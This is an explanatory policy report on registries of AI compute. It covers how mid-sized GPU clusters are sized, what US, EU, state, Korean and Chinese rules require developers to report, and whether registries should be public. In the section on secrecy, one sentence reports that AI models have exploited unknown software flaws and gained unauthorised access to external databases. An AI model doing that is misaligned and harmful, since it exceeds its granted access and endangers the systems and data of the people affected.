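# Public compute registries and public deliberation requirements for mid-sized GPU clusters

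## What a compute registry records and what counts as a mid-sized cluster

A compute registry is an official record of who holds large groups of AI chips, or of which AI training runs pass a set size. "Compute" means both the processing work that goes into training or running an AI model and the hardware that does it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already keep registries of chemicals, medicines and nuclear material. People who want similar oversight of AI often start with chips, because inspectors can count them, while data and software are easy to copy. Some of these people want the registry to be public, and some want a public review before anyone builds a cluster or trains a model on it.

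Most of the debate has been about the largest sites. Mid-sized clusters are harder to deal with because there are more of them, their owners include universities and start-ups as well as big companies, and there is no agreed definition of "mid-sized".

### Clusters, FLOP and FLOP/s

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010 because training a neural network also requires a huge number of simple calculations. Operators mount several chips in a server, fill racks with servers and connect the racks with fast networking to form a GPU cluster. The University of Florida (2025), for example, installed 63 servers with eight Nvidia chips in each, 504 chips in all. The glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a data centre as a facility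 that houses one or more clusters.

Training a large model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, until its output improves. This would take impractically long on one chip, so developers split the work across many, often thousands. The chips have to exchange their adjustments constantly, and on a slow network they spend much of their time idle, so developers prefer to keep them close together, though they don't strictly have to. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts chips as one cluster only if they are on one continuous campus (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025).

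Two easily confused measurements, FLOP and FLOP/s, come up in nearly every rule on this subject. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a cluster's capacity. The two are related like the distance a car has driven and its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers can attach duties to either quantity, using a training threshold set in total FLOP or a cluster threshold set in FLOP/s.

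Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on can estimate its total training compute. The usual rule of thumb, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a list of open models, is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The same rule gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

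Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure clusters in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips at 8 bits instead, and counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s.

### How long a cluster takes to train a model

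No cluster runs at its rated speed, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful training. The table below assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilisation, so each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Dividing the total FLOP by that figure, and then by the number of chips, gives the training time in seconds.

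| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Forty per cent utilization is a middling guess. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured 56% in its training runs on H100s, while *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% in a phase that used up to 512 GPUs. *Apertus* (2025) allows a check at larger scale. It describes a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model whose training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates that a realistic schedule is about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. The table's assumptions would give 48 days. The times could therefore be off by a factor of two, which matters less than it sounds because each row has at least ten times as many chips as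 the one above it.

The entries are also calculated as if the whole cluster were working on one job. Owners of shared machines rarely allow that. The University of Florida, for example, counts nearly 7,000 users on its system. It's safest to read each entry as roughly the fastest an owner could manage if nobody else were using the cluster.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. They could train a small experimental model in under three weeks, but training Qwen3-8B would take more than eight years. With a thousand H100s, training Qwen3-8B takes about seven weeks, and reaching 10^25 FLOP, the total at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", takes most of a year. Ten thousand chips reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. A hundred thousand chips take a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, the training threshold in the US executive order of October 2023.

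In this report, "mid-sized" means between about 16 and about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Both limits come from thresholds that policymakers and researchers have set or proposed. A proposed international agreement would register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and the American order called for reports on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 H100s. The largest cluster in this range has more than 6,000 times the capacity of the smallest, so a duty that seems reasonable at the top could be absurd at the bottom. It therefore helps to know which row of the table a proposed rule for mid-sized clusters is meant to cover.

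### Sizes and owners in late 2026

A cluster at the top of that range would have been the largest in the world two years ago. Epoch AI puts the record at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and finds that the record has doubled about every seven months. The largest site is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has about 1,019,000, and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has 818,000. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. This figure is idealised because the buildings on a site may not share a network, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that one site can handle many jobs in parallel.

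Universities tend to own clusters in the lower part of the range. Florida has 504 chips, and Harvard's Kempner Institute is expanding to 1,144 (John, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, 2026). The University of Texas has passed 5,000, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a machine called Horizon (UT Austin, *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI*, 2025). Clusters at public research centres are larger. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois is due to receive Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, in 2026, and another planned system, Solstice, would have 100,000 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). Because a Blackwell is faster than an H100, Solstice would be too large to count as mid-sized.

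SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) reports that the French start-up Mistral, which develops models, is equipping a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. Smaller cloud companies, which rent chips to others, often own clusters near the top of the range. Epoch AI lists about 32,000 H100-equivalents for Nscale's cluster at Sines, Portugal, which Microsoft uses. For CoreWeave's cluster at Marble, North Carolina, it lists 43,000 in March 2026 and 79,000 in May.

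Sites can also grow out of the range quickly. CoreWeave's site at Denton, Texas, had about 7,800 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of that year and 130,000 by late February 2026. With annual reporting, a regulator could have seen the site go from a fairly modest cluster to well over 100,000 H100-equivalents between one report and the next.

Nobody has a full count of mid-sized clusters. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. But they included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. With Colossus 2 as the leading machine, the cut-off would be nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents, which would exclude most of the university clusters above. Epoch AI's newer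 database of data centres generally starts at around 100 MW, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 1 MW per thousand, so most of the mid-sized range falls below its cut-off. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of compute.

### Chips, clusters, training runs and models

A registry could list any of four things, and a regulator would learn something different from each.

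An entry in a chip registry would give the chip's type, unique identifier, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have owners or data-centre operators file these details with a central regulator and update them at every sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales. A registry would also have to define what it counts as one GPU. SiliconANGLE describes each of Mistral's GB300 units as containing two GPUs, so 13,800 units could mean 27,600 GPUs, but Epoch AI has found that industry figures of this sort usually refer to single GPUs. Even with a perfect list of chips, a regulator could not tell which ones share a network, what they are being used for or who is renting them. Not knowing who rents them is a large gap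 because, as Sastry and colleagues note, most AI development takes place on rented chips.

A cluster registry has one entry per machine or site. Entries could resemble those in Epoch AI's public dataset, which list the number and type of chips, total performance, location, owner, date of first operation, and estimates of cost and power use. When an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips, Epoch AI writes a new entry and links it to the old one. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a registry of data centres, possibly those that draw more than 1 MW, which could cover sites that have no AI chips yet but might later. As with a chip registry, the regulator learns who owns the capacity but very little about its use. Any minimum size also creates a problem, because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, developers could spread one large training run over several sites of, say,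 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites have the same capacity as the cluster in the table's bottom row, although slower links between them would make training somewhat slower.

A registry of training runs would record computing work instead of equipment. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what AI developers disclose about their models, gives a usable list of fields: total compute, duration, hardware hours, the number and type of chips, and who provided them. The EngGPT2 run would be a fairly typical entry for a small cluster. It used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and about 250,000 GPU-hours, and cost an estimated €500,000. Its longest phase ran for about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, and a later phase ran for a week on 64 GPUs.

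What counts towards the total is disputed. Developers usually refine a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler say that fine-tuning typically adds only around 1% to the compute, but that refinements of all kinds can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would still count only the main run, because the known relation between compute and performance is based on it and because other companies often do the fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act suggests counting all compute used up to deployment. Under either method, the regulator sees only the runs that developers declare, not the chips that serve finished models to users.

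A model registry lists trained models. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before public deployment and check the entry twice a year. Each entry would describe the developer, the model's size and architecture, its training compute and data, the hardware in general terms, security measures, test results and plans for monitoring after release. This is the most detailed of the four records, but developers would file it last, after training is over, and a model that a company keeps for its own use might never appear. McKernon and colleagues would also set the registration threshold above the models already deployed when they wrote, in September 2024, so many models from mid-sized clusters would need no entry.

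### Recording, seeing and objecting

Proposals for registries combine the separate questions of what owners or developers must record, who may see the record, and who may object before the work begins.

McKernon and colleagues want a registry of models, favour some confidentiality, and rule out licensing, so nobody could use their registry to stop a model in advance. Epoch AI publishes what it can find out about data centres but has no say over whether anyone builds them. Other people may care mainly about the right to object. Neighbours of a proposed cluster need notice of it and enough detail to argue about, but a hearing on one building doesn't require a national register of all the others.

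## What governments have required AI developers to report

In October 2023 the US government planned to record who owned the country's largest clusters. It dropped the plan less than fifteen months later, before the Commerce Department had finished writing the rule. Laws passed since then in Europe, Asia and several American states mostly require developers to report on their models. These laws still use compute to determine who has to report, but an owner can usually comply without disclosing the size or location of its clusters.

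### The American order of 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers and cluster owners. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights (its parameters), and how it did in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

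Cluster owners had a simpler duty. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, regardless of how the chips were used. A cloud company that had never trained a model would therefore have had to report too.

Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if it could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s and its internal network was fast enough. The largest cluster in the world in September 2024 only roughly matched that speed. A university with a fairly ordinary machine could have crossed the biological threshold, because at 40% utilisation 16 H100s reach 10^23 operations in about six months and 1,000 reach it in three days.

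The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. On January 26, 2024 the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use models or planning to. Then, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September, it described how it would turn the survey into regular reporting. (It left biological models to a separate survey.)

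A company would have had to email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. The Bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

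The rule's requirement to look six months ahead would have helped with sites that grow fast. CoreWeave's site at Denton, Texas, grew past the cluster threshold in the first two months of 2026. If the rule had been in force, CoreWeave would have had to declare the expansion in its October 2025 notice, provided that it had planned the expansion by then and that the site counted as a single cluster.

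However, the Bureau's list of topics that its questions had to cover left out location and computing power, which Biden wanted reported for every cluster. The list repeated the topics he had set for models: training activities, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The Bureau was free to add questions and presumably would have. The proposal was also slightly narrower than Biden's order, which covered anyone who possessed a large cluster. The proposed trigger was acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one, which might have exempted an owner whose cluster was already running.

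The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich technology companies, exceeded the thresholds and would have had to report. It expected new respondents to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the paperwork, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. The rule also covered universities, because it defined companies to include academic institutions, but the Bureau didn't expect any to exceed the thresholds.

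Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industries that matter to national defence. The Bureau therefore justified the reports by military need. It argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so officials had to know how many companies could build them and how secure and reliable the models were. The Act let Biden compel answers without asking Congress for a new law, but it also more or less ruled out a public registry. Section 705 bars officials from publishing what companies tell them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so the public would have seen none of the answers. Wilful refusal to answer is punishable by a year in prison, which might have deterred executives, or a fine of up to $10,000, which was too small to deter any company on the Bureau's list.

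The Bureau took comments until October 11, 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The federal government collected some reports through the January 2024 survey, but quarterly reporting never started.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

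Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for developers to share "covered frontier models" with the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly objected that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The government keeps its review of the models classified. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing, so developers face no penalty for declining to take part.

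In *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date and says it goes further than Biden's order. That view is reasonable for models, because officials can now examine the model itself, whereas the Bureau would have read a company's description of it. But the order is a retreat on clusters, because nobody has to report one under the new framework, and a company that only rents out chips has no model to share.

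### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Biden's. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it judges the model to be just as capable.

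A developer that submits a notification must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy used. This documentation is closer to a record of training runs than anything in American law, but the developer gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request and doesn't have to publish it.

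The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version and doesn't specify what an entry should contain. A bare list of names would apparently satisfy it. Outsiders could still learn something useful from such a list, because most models would be on it for having passed 10^25 FLOP, but they wouldn't learn how far each model exceeded that threshold, who owned the chips or which country they were in.

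These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce them with fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European threshold is the most likely one for a mid-sized cluster to reach, since ten thousand H100s can reach it in about a month. Much serious work still falls below it. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, used about two-thirds of the threshold amount of compute. The Act applies to whoever offers a model on the European market, so a cluster owner that trains no models of its own has nothing to report.

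### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It uses Biden's old training threshold of 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

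SB 53 makes more information public than Biden's executive order did. Safety frameworks are fairly substantial, and anyone can compare what a company promised in one with what it later did. But a developer doesn't have to register with the state or say how much compute it used, except that the total evidently exceeds 10^26 operations.

### New York's register of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, days after Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. Hochul thought the bill was too vague about which duties applied to large models, and agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).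 They bring the law close to California's. The two states now have identical requirements for the safety frameworks and model reports that developers must publish, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amending bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in January defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. A start-up that adjusts someone else's enormous open model on a few dozen chips is not a "frontier developer", because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The bill exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research and Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium. As in California, a frontier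 developer with revenue of more than $500 million counts as a large one.

New York's main addition is registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of the registration section, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the developer's names and office addresses, three contacts, and its major owners, defined as anyone holding at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. It must also pay a share of the state's costs of running the system.

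This register lists developers and does not record chips, clusters, training runs or models. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statute excludes only those details, so it is unclear whether the published list will include the developers' owners.

The more revealing reports are confidential. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, the responsible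 office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report containing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Officials can also share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel between states, which would give more regulators access to the information but not the public.

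EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The office in charge, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and is still very new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time hire only in September. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and is still recruiting for it. That unit will also investigate harms from AI and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

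New York's statute sets a specific penalty for failing to register of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessments. Over a full year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Press reports have linked the portal to larger fines. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can seek these larger sums when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public about it. A court might decide that a disclosure statement is one of those documents, in which case a company that refused to register could face both penalties. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic facts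 about their models, but the section on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large ones.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes the law's requirements as close to those of the other two states, but says it adds independent audits of whether developers comply. An auditor could check what a company says about itself, which a published framework or a register entry does not allow. But the law covers frontier developers, and the owner of a mid-sized cluster is unlikely to be one.

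### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above it must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't provide for a public list of these systems.

China's filing requirement has no compute threshold. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, regardless of the size of the model or the number of chips behind it. The Administration publishes the names of services that have completed the filing. A service built on a small model can therefore appear on China's public list even if the model is far too small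 to come to a regulator's attention under the American state laws.

### What reaches the public, and what happens to mid-sized clusters

None of the laws described here makes owners register clusters as such. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | What goes to officials | What the public gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule | Runs above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology); clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Training plans, security, test results, clusters | Nothing | Rescinded January 2025 |
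| US order of 2026 | "Covered frontier models" | The model, up to 30 days before release | Nothing from the classified review | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Notification within two weeks; documentation on request | A list of models | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports within 15 days | Safety frameworks and model reports | In force |
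| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours, risk summaries | A list of large developers, safety frameworks and model reports | From January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent audits | Similar to California | From January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | No list | In force |
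| China's filing rules | Public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | A list of services | In force |

Among the owners described in the previous section, the University of Florida would need many months of uninterrupted training to reach even the European threshold, and its thousands of users would not accept losing access for that long. CoreWeave's cluster at Marble, North Carolina, could reach 10^26 FLOP in little more than a month. But if CoreWeave only rents the chips out, any duty falls on the customer who trains the model, and governments would not learn from these laws that the site exists.

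Mistral trains its own models. A training run on its cluster near Paris could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in under a month, and Mistral would then have to notify the European Commission. The European list would need to include the model's name, but not the cluster's size or location. Mistral could also use the same cluster for years on training runs just below the threshold without notifying anybody.

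Anyone who wants to know where the clusters are still has to rely on company announcements, local planning files and Epoch AI's outside estimates. Readers can use New York's official list to check which large developers have registered and to look up the safety frameworks they must publish. They could use the European list to see which models the Commission considers risky enough for extra duties.

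Of these laws, New York's leaves officials the most obvious room to ask about hardware. DIGIT can require additional information in the disclosure statement and write rules for further reporting or publication where it thinks they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly ask registered developers which clusters they train on, and publish some of the answers, without new legislation. But it would be asking only companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes nearly everyone whose largest cluster is mid-sized.

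## Should a compute registry be confidential or public?

If New York's DIGIT asked large developers which clusters they train on, it would have to decide who else could see the answers. Registry designers disagree sharply. One proposal would let the public find out little more than whether a model has an entry, while another would by default publish online who owns powerful AI chips.

Much of the disagreement goes away if each item in the registry is considered separately. CoreWeave would lose little if a registry disclosed that it has a large cluster in Denton, Texas, because Epoch AI already lists it, but it could lose a lot of business if the registry disclosed which customers were currently renting the chips and for what.

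### The case for secrecy

A registry is most useful to a government as an early warning. Officials who know who owns the big clusters know roughly who could train a powerful model in the next few months, and they can ask those owners about their plans and security before anything goes wrong. A confidential registry gives them the same warning as a public one. Since publication has drawbacks, it needs a separate justification.

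McKernon and colleagues, who favour confidentiality, set out most of the drawbacks of a public registry. The location of a data centre could help a saboteur or a spy, and an inventory of its hardware could help a hacker plan a theft. A competitor who learned how large a model was, and how much compute and data went into it, could copy the approach or rush to beat it. Companies would also object to handing over their client lists.

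Owners may disclose more if only the government will read what they submit. There is a little evidence for this from China. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters in its public dataset because of reports that Chinese organisations became less open after American think tanks began writing about them. But those organisations were disclosing voluntarily and could simply stop. An owner with a legal duty to report couldn't stop so easily, though it could still leave things out and hope that nobody checks.

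McKernon and colleagues add that a private registry would be quicker to set up, because it would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal disputes and less resistance from AI companies. That is a fair reason to start with a private registry but a much worse reason to keep it private, since a government register of a powerful industry should presumably face public scrutiny. Resistance may also have softened since they wrote in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports two strict new California bills, one of which would make companies publish how they use their compute, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. These are personal opinions, which their employers may not share.

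A confidential registry also depends on officials' ability to protect it. In 2015 hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge. The risk has probably grown. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A confidential file listing the owner, address and customers of every large cluster would be an obvious target, while a public register would contain nothing worth stealing. One way to reduce the risk is to collect less information, which is the approach McKernon and colleagues chose for hardware.

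### A confidential register of models

McKernon and colleagues suggest, for example, that their registry include any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or any that uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running. The compute threshold would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on data about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, cyberattacks, or an AI's ability to copy and improve itself, and for models found to make such work easier for newcomers.

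The lower threshold matters a great deal for mid-sized clusters because a thousand H100s can cross it within days. A start-up training a cybersecurity model on a modest cluster would have to register the model, even though its training run used only a thousandth of the compute that triggers the general rule. President Biden's order had the same lower threshold, but only for biological models.

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. Other industries often require registration earlier. In the United States, companies register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities register at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before release, and they would eventually like governments to see models earlier. For now, they think early entries would be unreliable, because developers wouldn't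 yet know the final compute or the test results. They also think early registration would burden developers unnecessarily, because many models are never released.

This choice fits poorly with the best argument for secrecy. If officials first hear of a model shortly before its release, they get little warning of who was able to train it. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, which covered the next six months, would have given them more warning. McKernon and colleagues thought that rule's quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers, and chose updates twice a year because yearly ones would become outdated. To reduce paperwork further, they would let similar models share an entry. A developer would submit a full new entry only when a model exceeded the best of its family by, say, 20% in size, compute or data.

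They decided against asking for a detailed hardware inventory because they judged that it would anger companies and offer policymakers no clear immediate benefit. A developer would instead report the total FLOP/s of the clusters it used to train and run its models, and name any cloud provider. They also recommend, less strongly, asking for the number and type of chips. They don't list location, so an official could learn that a developer has 10^19 FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, without learning which country the clusters are in.

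Even this registry would let anyone look up whether a developer had registered a particular model, and businesses would have to check before using one that met the criteria. McKernon and colleagues expect the loss of customers to punish an unregistered developer more effectively than a fine. A cluster registry could work the same way, with customers checking that a site was registered before renting its chips. This would require publishing the names of registered sites, but not the contents of their entries.

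### A public register of chip owners

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) examines a possible American rule requiring owners to register high-end AI chips and report transfers. Cheng wrote it at the research organisation Convergence Analysis and later helped write the model registry proposal there. Chips are attractive to regulators because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and few companies can make them, so a register could start at the factory.

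OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, is a proposed international non-profit that would track each chip from manufacture until it was scrapped. The manufacturer would give every chip an identifier that was hard to remove or forge, ideally a cryptographic key built into the silicon, and send the identifier to the non-profit. At each sale, the buyer would confirm the transfer within about seven days, so that an owner couldn't hide chips by naming a buyer who never received them. Companies would prove their identity when they opened an account, and declare their ultimate owners so that nobody could hide a cluster behind a shell company. Cloud companies would also report rentals within about seven days.

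Gamers also buy powerful chips, and few people would want them all listed in a global registry. A shop would record a sale to a gamer with an order number, and the chip would not be tracked further unless a high-risk owner later bought it. Whoever ran OHGOOD would have to decide which owners count as low-risk. Depending on that decision, a start-up with 16 H100s might appear only in a retailer's records, or it might have to keep a public entry up to date for years.

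To encourage honest reporting, the manufacturer could pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, which the non-profit would return over five years to whoever owned the chip at the time. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. An owner with a thousand chips could collect $400,000 a year, which is a decent incentive to keep accurate records, and investigators would learn from an unclaimed payment that a chip had gone missing. But someone who had already paid $40 million for a secret cluster would be unlikely to give it up to recover a $2 million deposit.

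The proposal outlines several levels of access. Each government could see only the chips in its own territory, or all members of a treaty could see everything. Trusted researchers could apply for access, as they do for some census and health data. The proposal recommends full publication as the starting point and compares the register with the International Atomic Energy Agency's public list of nuclear reactors.

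McKernon and colleagues cite the same agency in favour of secrecy, because only its staff and member states can see most of its records of nuclear material. Both comparisons are accurate. A reactor is very hard to hide and won't be stolen, but a record of where uranium is kept could help a thief. A large data centre is much more like the reactor. A thief would want to steal a model's weights from it, and a register of clusters doesn't have to record where those are.

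OHGOOD also reveals less about location than its openness suggests. The register would start by recording who owns the chips and leave their data centre locations for later. Its first public entries might therefore show that a company owned 5,000 H100s without giving an address.

### The case for publication

A confidential registry can be incomplete, out of date or badly enforced for years without anyone outside noticing. For example, the law kept the answers to the Commerce Department's January 2024 survey from the public, so outsiders can't tell whether companies answered fully or whether officials did anything useful with what they learned. If a registry is public, a company's former engineer, a local reporter or a competitor could point out that a cluster is missing. The state wouldn't have to pay these people, and some of them know more about the clusters than its inspectors do.

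Publication also lets people check companies, but a reader who can't visit the site can't tell a false entry from a true one. GovAI describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to deal with this by having companies disclose their evidence while government bodies verify it. A compute register would need something similar, because the public would be good at noticing missing clusters but worse than inspectors at counting the chips in listed ones.

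A mandatory register would give researchers a proper measure of who controls AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues estimated companies' share of AI supercomputer performance from a dataset that covers a small part of the world's chips, and a register could replace that estimate with a count. The register wouldn't have to be public for this. A statistics office could publish a country's total capacity, the share held by the five largest owners and the number of clusters in each size range, and keep the individual returns confidential.

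A public register might also help competitors trust each other. Suppose two companies both promise to limit the compute they spend on building more capable models. Each will be tempted to break the promise if it suspects the other of doing so, and confidential reports to the government would not ease that suspicion. Published figures would at least let each company see what the other had reported and object if the figures made no sense. If the United States and China agreed to limits, each would also need to see the other's register, but they could exchange registers privately, so the need for mutual trust is a weaker reason for publication between states than between companies.

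### Records that are public, or soon could be

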